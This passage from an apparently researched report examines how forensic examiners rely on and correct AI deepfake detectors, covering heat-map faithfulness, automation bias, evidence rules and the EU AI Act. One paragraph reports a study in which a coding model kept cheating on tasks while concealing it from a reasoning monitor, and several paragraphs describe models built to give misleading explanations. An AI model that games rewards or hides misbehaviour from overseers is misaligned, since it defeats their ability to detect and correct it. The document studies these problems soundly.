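| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The product was fictitious and its errors were planted, so these figures show how strongly a trusted suggestion can mislead an expert, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

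Other studies find that experts rely on AI too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Over-reliance and under-reliance can also occur together. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared professionals on a dermatology task with non-experts on an art task. Misleading advice lowered the share of correct answers from 51.0% to 43.9% in dermatology and from 51.2% to 34.0% in art. The dermatology participants were better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong (a score of 0.85 against 0.67), but less willing to give up a wrong answer when the AI was right (0.10 against 0.31). Because the tasks also differed, expertise may not be the only cause.

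Experts can also count the same evidence twice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

To see why the overlap matters, suppose a clip is equally likely to be real or fake. An examiner notices a blur along the jaw that is four times as common in fakes as in real clips, and the detector's output is also four times as common in fakes. If the two clues are independent, the odds are 16 to 1 that the clip is fake, a probability of 94%. If the detector is responding to the same blur, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. A faithful heat map could help by showing the examiner that both conclusions rest on the jaw.

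Stewart and Kukucka recommend controlling the order in which examiners receive information, a method called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the evidence and records a judgement before seeing any scores or ranks. They may then change their mind, but the record shows what they changed and when. In the fingerprint study *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners similarly marked the features of the crime-scene print and recorded whether it was usable before they saw the print to compare it with. The study used this order for every comparison, so it offers no evidence that the order reduces errors.

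A fixed order takes extra time, though neither study measures how much. In the time budget described earlier, two examiners needed about 22 hours to read 500 heat maps and correct 50 of them. If each examiner spent two extra minutes per clip forming and recording a first opinion, the total would rise by 33 hours. Recording first opinions for only a random tenth of the clips would add just over three hours and still give the laboratory a rough idea of how often the detector changes an examiner's mind.

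Another safeguard is a second examiner who does not know the first one's conclusion, though it requires a second examination. The Dutch police fingerprint system includes this kind of blind check, according to *Digital capture of fingerprints in a disaster victim identification setting*. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, propose the Dutch workflow as a benchmark for other forces. But a ranked list that both examiners see is still a source of shared bias.

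### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Ideally, an explanation makes people more likely to follow a system when it is right and less likely to follow it when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested displays that ranged from sparse to detailed, with an AI that was right 75% of the time.

| Display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
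| Sparsest | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Most detailed | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People did better with the detailed display only because they agreed with the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. The detailed display would have looked like a success if only overall accuracy had been reported. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues similarly found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

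Heat maps may be worse for accuracy than other explanations. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy generally fell when they saw the AI's heat map and rose again when they saw its diagnosis and confidence. The heat map evidently led some to abandon a correct answer, which may also be a problem for correction loops that rely on heat maps.

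*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, finds mixed results for heat maps and more consistent benefits from examples, such as similar past cases or altered images. But the study it rates as the strongest evidence, with 118 participants, found that altered images scored higher on measures such as trust and satisfaction, and people can trust an explanation more without getting better at noticing errors.

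The same review describes two designs meant to make clinicians think before they agree with the machine. One shows evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other shows similar cases instead of a heat map. Both improved accuracy, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants. ProtoExplorer's prototypes are also examples, so a natural design to test with examiners would show the best matches from genuine and manipulated videos side by side.

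The evidence on deepfakes is more limited. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI predictions or explanations helped people spot them. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), which tested people without AI, concludes that controlled experiments are still needed to establish whether detector outputs and explanations help. It recommends measuring appropriate reliance and performance on new material as well as accuracy. Neither paper reports a test of trained examiners working with a detector.

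Before opening a heat map, an examiner could mark the places where they see signs of manipulation. Comparing those marks with the heat map would show where the examiner's judgement, formed without the machine's influence, differs from the machine's output. This takes longer than reading the heat map alone, and none of these experiments tested it.

### Person, machine and team

Saying that an AI helps an expert can mean that the two together are more accurate than the expert alone, or that they are more accurate than either one alone. Suppose an examiner working alone is right 70% of the time, the detector 85%, and the examiner with the detector's help 82%. The team is 12 points more accurate than the examiner but 3 points less accurate than the detector, so the detector helps only in the first sense.

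The 3-point loss comes from the examiner's interventions. Out of 1,000 clips, the detector gets 850 right and 150 wrong. If the examiner corrects 55 of the errors but overrules 85 of the right answers, the team gets 820 right. To beat the detector, the examiner would have to correct more answers than they spoiled, which is difficult when the detector's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by almost six to one. The team could still improve a lot, because if the examiner and the detector made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 95.5% of the clips.

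*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Human-AI teams did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Neither providing explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

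In the reviewed studies, how well teams of people and AI performed depended on which was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the team did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but where the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

| Task | Person | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

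Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, examiners who improve on one detector's results could worsen the results of a better detector, even if they are as skilled as before.

In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, people matched faces more accurately with a program's help, but never as accurately as the program alone. In one test, the program made mistakes only on pairs that more than 89% of people normally got right. Participants often failed to correct even these mistakes, and they overruled many of the program's correct answers. Kokje and colleagues also found that people working with a program did no better on average than the program alone, although some individuals did.

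Part of the trouble may be that these experiments rarely give people a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Where people saw explanations without this feedback, teams did worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, teams seemed to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty interval includes zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

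Forensic examiners seldom learn the truth about a real case. Even a conviction does not confirm their judgement, because the verdict may have depended on their evidence. A laboratory would have to give them feedback using practice clips of known origin. At three minutes per clip, 100 clips would take each examiner five hours.

Another option is to collect the two judgements separately and combine them with a formula. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 2,100 medical cases in which combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either people or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of errors. NIST found that combining one trained face examiner with one top algorithm gave better results than combining several examiners. Neither result depends on the expert knowing when to trust the machine. But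 no single line of reasoning supports the combined score, so an examiner may find it hard to explain in court.

Independent human work can also be slow. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gave a 20-item face comparison test to several groups, with people and programs working separately. On a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing, individual forensic examiners scored 91.0%, programs 87.6% and forensic laboratories, which decide as a group, 97.4%. The examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per item. A laboratory that wants independent judgement of this quality on every clip will need far more than the few minutes assumed in the earlier budget.

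### When the expert's answers become training data

In a correction loop, the machine can influence the expert's judgement, which then affects the machine through the expert's corrections. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this effect with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" for 65% of new groups.

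The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on other sets of labels with the same bias of about 3 points.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| True answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 50 points |

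If labels are assigned at random, with 53% of them "sad", the faces don't help predict them, and the network is most accurate when it answers "sad" every time. Corrections from examiners who often disagree could similarly turn a slight shared tendency into a strong one.

New participants then worked with the biased network. In each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% for people who saw another person's answers. Their first answers also shifted toward "sad", from 49.9% before working with the network to 56.3% while working with it (d = 0.84, a large effect on a scale similar to Hedges' g), and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw human answers showed no such shift.

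The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points (d = 0.32), while a biased one raised their estimates by about 2 points (d = 0.28). Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong. An examiner's belief that a detector has not affected them is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't.

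The participants were members of the public making quick judgements, and examiners with more time and training may drift less. The researchers also stopped the experiment with faces after one round, without retraining the network on the new participants' answers, so they did not test whether the bias would grow over repeated rounds, as it might in a correction loop.

The results nevertheless show a weakness in recording a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. Participants did this on every trial, and these first answers drifted. The procedure stops the machine's answer to the current case from influencing the expert's first judgement, but the expert still carries over what they absorbed from earlier cases.

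*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. In a correction loop, the same record would let developers train on first judgements alone or compare them with the final ones. To detect a slow drift in judgement, a laboratory's examiners would also need to judge a fixed set of clips of known origin without the detector, before they start using it and every few months afterwards. Judging 50 clips would take five hours, the same as for the planted clips described earlier. If the examiners increasingly made the detector's typical mistakes, the laboratory could stop using their corrections before the next round of training.

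## Whose reasoning a corrected explanation shows, and who answers for it

After an examiner corrects a detector's heat maps, the maps tend to resemble the examiner's own marks. For example, they may stop highlighting a logo in the corner and start highlighting the edge of the jaw, where the examiner would have looked. Before the correction, a highlighted jaw would have been modest evidence that the detector had found a sound clue. It is weaker evidence afterwards, because the laboratory has trained the detector to highlight the jaw.

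The examiner might then testify that the software also highlighted the jaw. A jury could take this as two independent opinions, although the examiner chose the region for both. The detector's result on a new clip can still be partly independent, because the examiner trained it to use that region but didn't train it on this particular jaw. The more often the examiner and the detector make the same mistakes, the less their agreement adds as evidence. A laboratory can measure this by testing both on clips of known origin.

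### Why agreement with the expert stops being a test

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warn researchers not to confuse faithful explanations with plausible ones. They write about programs that process language, but the argument applies equally to images. People who rate an explanation don't know what the model did, so Jacovi and Goldberg advise against measuring faithfulness by human ratings or by comparison with human explanations. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge would act on reasons the model never used.

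A correction loop trains a model to match human explanations, although some researchers reject that comparison as a test. In Satriani and colleagues' gender-classification experiment, for instance, the same outlines supplied the corrections and the standard for scoring the heat maps. A better match therefore shows that the heat maps moved towards the outlines, but not whether the network's reasoning improved.

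Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI saw a related effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They trained a coding model that wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and penalized it whenever a second model found signs of cheating in that reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with more of it, the coding model still cheated at a significant rate and its written reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. A program made these corrections, not a human expert, so the experiment shows what strong pressure on an explanation can do, but not how often examiners' corrections would have this effect.

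### Changing the explanation and keeping the predictions

Several studies have deliberately changed explanations while barely changing the predictions. Heo, Joo and Moon, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), altered three standard image classifiers to make their heat maps badly misleading, with little loss of accuracy. The effect carried over to explanation methods they had not targeted. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built classifiers that based their decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, while two popular explanation methods often listed harmless features instead. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), proved that for any classifier, there is another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily different heat maps.

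Marking a logo can lead to a misleading explanation even when the examiner isn't trying to deceive anyone, because training only lowers the loss, and a misleading explanation can lower it as much as a better reason. The earlier example of the penalty on input gradients compared two models on the input (1, 1), where the second feature was a confounder. The table adds a third model between them. Its steep switch on the confounder adds about 2 to the total if the feature is clearly positive and subtracts about 2 if it is clearly negative.

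| | Relies on the confounder | Relies on it through a switch | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total z | x₁ + 2x₂ | x₁ + 2 tanh(5x₂) | 3x₁ |
| Probability of the true label | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Penalty before λ | 3.28 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| Probability of the true label after the confounder flips to −1 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.953 |

The switch is flat near 1, so a small nudge to the confounder changes almost nothing and the penalty is close to zero. On this input, the penalty is almost the same for the second and third models. Flipping the confounder does distinguish them, because the second model changes its answer, as the first does. The second model's gradient is accurate about small nudges, and misleads only if the examiner takes it to show what would happen without the logo.

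### When a correction changes the reasoning

The deliberate manipulations prove that an explanation can change on its own, but not that this is what usually happens in ordinary corrections. Some experiments described earlier are good evidence that it isn't. The corrected networks recovered their accuracy on decoy digits whose patches no longer indicated the answer, and the corrected sugar beet network did better than the original after the researchers erased the background. In both cases the evidence came from the networks' answers on altered pictures, and heat maps alone could not have provided it.

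Counterexamples have an advantage here because they change the training pictures and leave the explanation out of the loss, so training can't reduce the loss just by improving the heat map. A network might still learn to ignore the particular blank patches and substitute logos it saw in training, while still responding to the original logo under slightly different conditions. A laboratory needs to test the result whichever method it used.

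### Tests of what the detector now uses

The most direct test is to remove the confounder. A technician takes fake clips with the logo, covers it, and checks whether the detector still classifies them as fake. If many answers change, the detector was using the logo. If they stay the same, it may still be using the logo, because either the logo or the seam of the face swap may be enough for it to call a clip fake. The table shows how three simplified detectors would classify clips with each combination of logo and seam.

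| What the clip contains | Uses only the seam | Uses only the logo | Uses either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seam and logo | Fake | Fake | Fake |
| Seam without logo | Fake | Real | Fake |
| Logo without seam | Real | Fake | Fake |
| Neither | Real | Real | Real |

Covering the logo on a fake clip moves it from the first row to the second. This exposes the detector that uses only the logo, but the other two give the same answers in both rows. To tell those two apart, the technician has to add the logo to genuine clips, as in the third row. A laboratory that only tested clips with the logo removed could approve a detector that would call an innocent person's video fake because of the website it came from.

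How the technician removes a feature can also affect the result. In the sugar beet experiment, the measured benefit of the correction depended heavily on which colour replaced the background. A blank rectangle is unusual in a video, so the detector might react to the rectangle itself. Using several replacements helps show whether a result depends on one of them.

Adding a feature can also test for some confounders that nobody can mark on a heat map, such as the traces of a video compressor. A technician could run genuine clips through the same compressor and count how many the detector then labeled as fake. But both kinds of test require someone to suspect the confounder first. Testing the detector on clips from a new source can reveal confounders that nobody suspected, but a drop in accuracy wouldn't identify the cause, since the new fakes might be harder to detect.

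Checking the heat maps with an explanation method that was not used in the correction can help, but agreement between the two methods is not conclusive, because Heo and colleagues' manipulations carried over between methods.

A different check is to ask experts who took no part in the correction whether the new heat maps look sensible. If they find the maps as sensible as the original examiner did, the maps don't merely reflect one person's habits. But these experts are still only judging plausibility, and people from the same profession may share a mistaken belief about what matters. It would be more useful to show them a heat map and have them predict how the detector's answer will change when a technician covers the highlighted region. Wrong predictions would show that the map is misleading about the detector or that the experts misread it.

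### How much of the result belongs to the expert

None of these tests shows who caused an improvement. To find out, a laboratory needs to train a third version of the model for the same extra time without the expert's marks. If accuracy on clean clips was 60% before, 66% after plain retraining and 80% after retraining with the marks, the marks account for 14 of the 20 points. Retraining with irrelevant marks is another useful comparison, because one method in Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark improved almost as much with masks over empty pixels as with incomplete masks.

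It can be impossible to divide the credit among several experts. On the clothing pictures in the same benchmark, counterexamples raised accuracy by 29.4 points with complete masks, but by only 3.4 with masks covering half the required area. If two examiners had each marked a different half and the laboratory had combined their marks into one complete mask, leaving out either examiner's work would reduce the gain by about 26 points. Crediting each examiner with that loss would assign 52 points of credit for an improvement of 29.4. The laboratory could agree to split the credit equally, but it would not have measured each examiner's share.

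Human and machine contributions become inseparable in the sense that a laboratory often can't tell how much each contributed to the result. It can measure what a whole set of corrections did to a model, but the effect of one correction depends on the others and on what the network had already learned.

### Keeping the contributions on record

Teso and colleagues pass on design principles for systems that people correct through explanations. Users should be able to reverse their changes easily and see what effect their feedback had. The system should always honour feedback, since people may stop giving it if nothing happens. They note that no general method yet satisfies all the principles. In forensics, always honouring feedback is risky because the feedback may be wrong, so it matters more that users can reverse changes and see their effects, both of which depend on a record.

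| What the laboratory saves | What someone could later find out |
|---|---|
| The model before and after each round, with its training data and settings | Whether the corrections changed the output for a disputed clip |
| Each correction, its author, the heat map they saw and their reason | Who ruled out the logo, and why |
| All test results for each version, including failures | How often the version used in the case makes mistakes |
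| The examiner's judgement before seeing any output | Whether the examiner changed their mind afterwards |
| The output shown to the examiner and the final conclusion | How far the conclusion follows the machine |

Suppose version 12 of a detector gave a disputed clip a 91% probability of being fake, and version 13, trained on two examiners' corrections, gave it 58%. The examiner in the case first wrote "no opinion" but, after seeing version 13's output, concluded that the clip was almost certainly fake. A defence lawyer with the record could ask why the corrections lowered the probability so much, and why the examiner went from no opinion to near certainty after seeing a probability of only 58%.

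The record also needs to include discarded versions of the model. With a program like ProtoExplorer, an examiner in casework could keep changing the model and reanalysing the disputed video until the detector gave the verdict they expected. If each change had an independent one-in-ten chance of producing that verdict, ten changes would produce it at least once 65% of the time. The verdict would then mostly reflect the examiner's persistence. A laboratory can prevent this by locking the version before the examiner opens the case and making corrections only on other clips.

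A record preserves the order of events but not their causes. It can't show whether the heat map or a second look at the clip changed an examiner's mind, or how strongly earlier cases had shaped their first judgement. The first row of the table is easier to interpret because anyone with the saved versions can rerun them.

### What a US federal court requires of an expert

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) lets a qualified expert give an opinion if the party offering the testimony shows that it more likely than not meets four conditions. The right-hand column gives a possible meaning of each condition for an examiner who used a corrected detector.

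| Condition in Rule 702 | What it might mean for the examiner |
|---|---|
| The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury | The examiner can add something to the detector's score, such as what a face swap looks like |
| The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data | The clip is clear enough, and the laboratory can produce the relevant records |
| The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods | The laboratory has tested the corrected version, not just the original |
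| The opinion reflects a reliable application to the case | The test clips resembled the disputed one in ways that matter, such as compression |

The "more likely than not" standard applies to the proof of these conditions, so a detector isn't admissible merely because it is right 51% of the time. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, describes the federal trial judge as a gatekeeper. Judges used to decide whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the principles behind an opinion. Now they must decide for themselves whether the principles are reliable and whether the expert applied them reliably.

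Judge Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that the standard was added to the rule's text in 2023 because many courts had left these conditions for juries to weigh. Furman also confirms that Rule 702 covers AI when a testifying expert uses it to reach a conclusion. The rule therefore already applies to an examiner who testifies with the help of a detector.

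Alam and Altiparmak think opacity makes AI analysis hard to admit as evidence, because nobody can justify the analysis to legal standards. A corrected heat map could make the analysis look less opaque without making it any less opaque. A judge who accepted the map as an account of how the detector reached its result would be in much the same position as the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. The examiner may not be able to help, because an expert on faces can explain why a logo is irrelevant but not necessarily what the network now does instead.

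### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 may not apply if nobody testifies as an expert. Furman's example is a witness who "pressed the button" on a face recognition program and does not know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four conditions to AI output offered without an expert. The first version, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered "machine-generated evidence" and exempted basic scientific instruments. The committee released it for public comment in August 2025.

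According to Furman, most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought courts were already receiving machine-generated evidence without experts. Others worried that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

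In May 2026 the committee revised the text to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side. Except in rare cases, the revised draft requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Its explanatory note lists questions for the judge, including whether the training data represent the relevant population, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. The list also includes whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.

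Under the note's sensible approach, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. For a corrected detector, such studies would be better evidence than a heat map that the laboratory had trained to look right.

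Alam and Altiparmak count the accused among the people with an interest in how a forensic system works, but point out that this knowledge could help them evade it. A forger who saw a list of corrections would learn which clues the detector no longer uses. A court could limit who sees the list, but the defence's expert would still need it to check the result.

The committee did not ask for a new round of public comment and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from a group that represents corporate and defence lawyers, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Its prospects looked worse by early November, when Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut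 As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not change the position of an examiner who testifies as an expert.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes but is holding it in reserve. A party who claims that a video is fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the video would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. A detector's output could matter at either step. For now the committee sees little need for the rule, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

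### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

EU law sets requirements for the system's design as well as duties for the people who use it. Under the AI Act's current article on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output.

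Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. That probably covers a police deepfake detector. Knowing about automation bias would give its examiners only limited protection, since people in one face-matching experiment followed a program's verdicts even after researchers told them to ignore it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the detector has an override button, but only an experiment could show whether examiners use it at the right times.

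Article 14 has a stricter rule for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These include some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. Where the rule applies, "separately" ought to mean a blind check like the one in the Dutch police fingerprint system.

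These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies lightening the burden on companies by citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also softens the general duty on AI literacy, so that organisations must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

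Article 14 mainly covers people who watch and override a system, but an examiner in a correction loop also changes it. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties. Changes that the original provider planned and assessed in advance would not normally count as substantial modifications. A laboratory that retrained a purchased detector on its examiners' marks would need to know before the first round of retraining whether it counted as one.

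### Blame and control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for automated systems over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated that the system had signaled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, when it had stuck open. The light was accurate about the signal but misleading about the valve, much as the gradient in the worked example gave accurate information about small nudges but was misleading about the confounder.

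An examiner could end up in the operators' position. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that oversight depends on a person's training, authority and knowledge of AI. If the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely that person followed the instructions. An examiner with three minutes for each clip may follow every instruction and still miss a confounder that the heat map did not highlight.

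The examiner in a correction loop has more control than Elish's operators, and should answer for a careless mark. But the examiner usually didn't choose the training clips, the network or the strength of the penalty. If the log listed the author of every mark but not who made those choices, the examiner would be the easiest person to blame. The log therefore also has to record the developers' decisions and who approved each new version for casework.

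There is a good case for keeping one named examiner responsible for the conclusion. A lawyer can cross-examine a person, and Furman's report treats the inability to cross-examine AI as a lasting concern. An examiner who has to defend an opinion also has a reason to check it, and can decline to give it. Without such a person, the developer could blame the corrections, the laboratory could blame the network, and the defendant would have nobody to question.

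An examiner can be answerable for a conclusion without taking the blame for everything that led to it. The examiner can answer for their own judgement, their corrections and the decision to rely on the detector. The laboratory can answer for its tests and the time it allowed, and the developer for faults that neither the examiner nor the laboratory could reasonably have found. This division is fair only if the examiner is free not to rely on the detector. If the laboratory can't supply error rates for the version in use, the examiner should be able to leave the detector's output out of the report without having to justify the delay to a supervisor.

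## How seldom the human part is tested

An examiner deciding whether to rely on a detector would want to know how well other examiners have performed using its explanations. Few studies provide that evidence, and researchers have pointed out the gap since at least 2017.

Alam and Altiparmak wrote that too few researchers had studied the human's role in XAI, citing a map of the literature by Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*. Abdul and colleagues started with 289 papers on explanations and collected 12,412 papers that cited them. They plotted papers near each other if they were often cited together, and used software to sort the texts into topics. Research on recommender systems, smart homes and similar applications strongly emphasized tests with real users. The newer research on interpretable machine learning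 mostly validated its methods on existing datasets and had little contact with human-computer interaction research. Most of its explanations were also static, so users could not explore them. Abdul and colleagues described this pattern but did not count how many papers had tested an explanation on people.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed the 23 items on a workshop's reading list, which researchers in the field had helped to compile, and judged 17 of them to be about explainable AI. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with no method to test. Of the other 14, four used data from human behavioural studies to evaluate their explanations. Miller and colleagues call their count illustrative, and they don't think every paper needs an experiment with people. They accept indirect tests, especially for methods in early development.

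### A search of 18,254 papers

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count human studies across the whole field. They spent three months with a professional librarian refining two searches of Scopus, a database of research publications. The first search looked for "XAI", or for words such as "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". It found 18,254 papers, excluding reviews and papers not in English. The second search narrowed these to 253 papers that also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview".

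Three people with a background in XAI scored each of these papers 1 if it had tested its method on people and 0 if it had not. Comparing a model's output with labels that people had supplied earlier did not count as a human test, and neither did a claim that the model was explainable by design. The team set aside 16 papers as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 had a human study, or 54% of the papers on topic and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

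The 54% comes from reading the papers, but the 0.7% depends on the search. The team did not read the 18,001 papers that the second search rejected, and counted them all as having no human study. That search covered only titles and abstracts, so it missed any study described only in a paper's main text. Its terms also omitted "user study", so an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 40 radiologists" would not have matched.

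The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. If r is the share of the rejected papers that do contain a human study, then

true share = (128 + 18,001 × r) / 18,254

With r at 5%, the true share would be 5.6%, and with r at 20%, it would be 20.4%. The team could have narrowed this range with little work by reading a random sample of the rejected papers. If it had read 200 and found no human study, it could have been fairly confident that r was below 1.5% and the true share below about 2.2%.

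Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had missed nine out of every ten human studies, only 7% of the papers would have tested their methods on people. But the paper gives no estimate of how many the search missed, so the true share could be higher than 7%.

The total of 18,254 also includes papers that may not need a user study. Suh and colleagues mention research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, though they believe such work is a small minority. Specialists can check these discoveries directly. A laboratory can also test altered clips to find out whether a detector still uses a logo, without a user study.

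Even the 54% needs care, because "human feedback" was among the search terms. Some of the papers that scored 0 had used data from people to train a model but had not promised to test it on them. A paper about a correction loop could also match that term and score 0 because a script had supplied all the feedback. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly half of the papers that promised a human test failed to deliver one.

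Suh and colleagues also misreport the 2017 count on which they based their scoring. They write that none of the 23 papers included empirical testing, but Miller and colleagues found it in four of the on-topic papers.

### Why other audits find higher rates

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, then read the main text of the relevant ones. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, 22% included a user study, and a third offered only examples that looked convincing. The share with user studies stayed at around 20% even as other kinds of testing became more common. Only 23% of the papers with user studies had recruited domain experts, or about 16 papers (5% of the 312).

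In the newest audit, from July 2026, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% of the papers as mainly proposing a new method and 11% as claiming to include a user study. With the same procedure, the share claiming a user study was about 19% at a computer vision conference in 2025 and 20% at a language-processing conference. The audit did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

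The team checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, and agreed with 88% of its answers. If the model had been wrong 12% of the time on the question about user studies, it would have reported user studies in about 12% of papers even if none had any. The model's error rate on that question is probably lower, because the question is simpler than most of the others, but 25 answers spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm this.

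| Audit | Papers in the total | How it identified human studies | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
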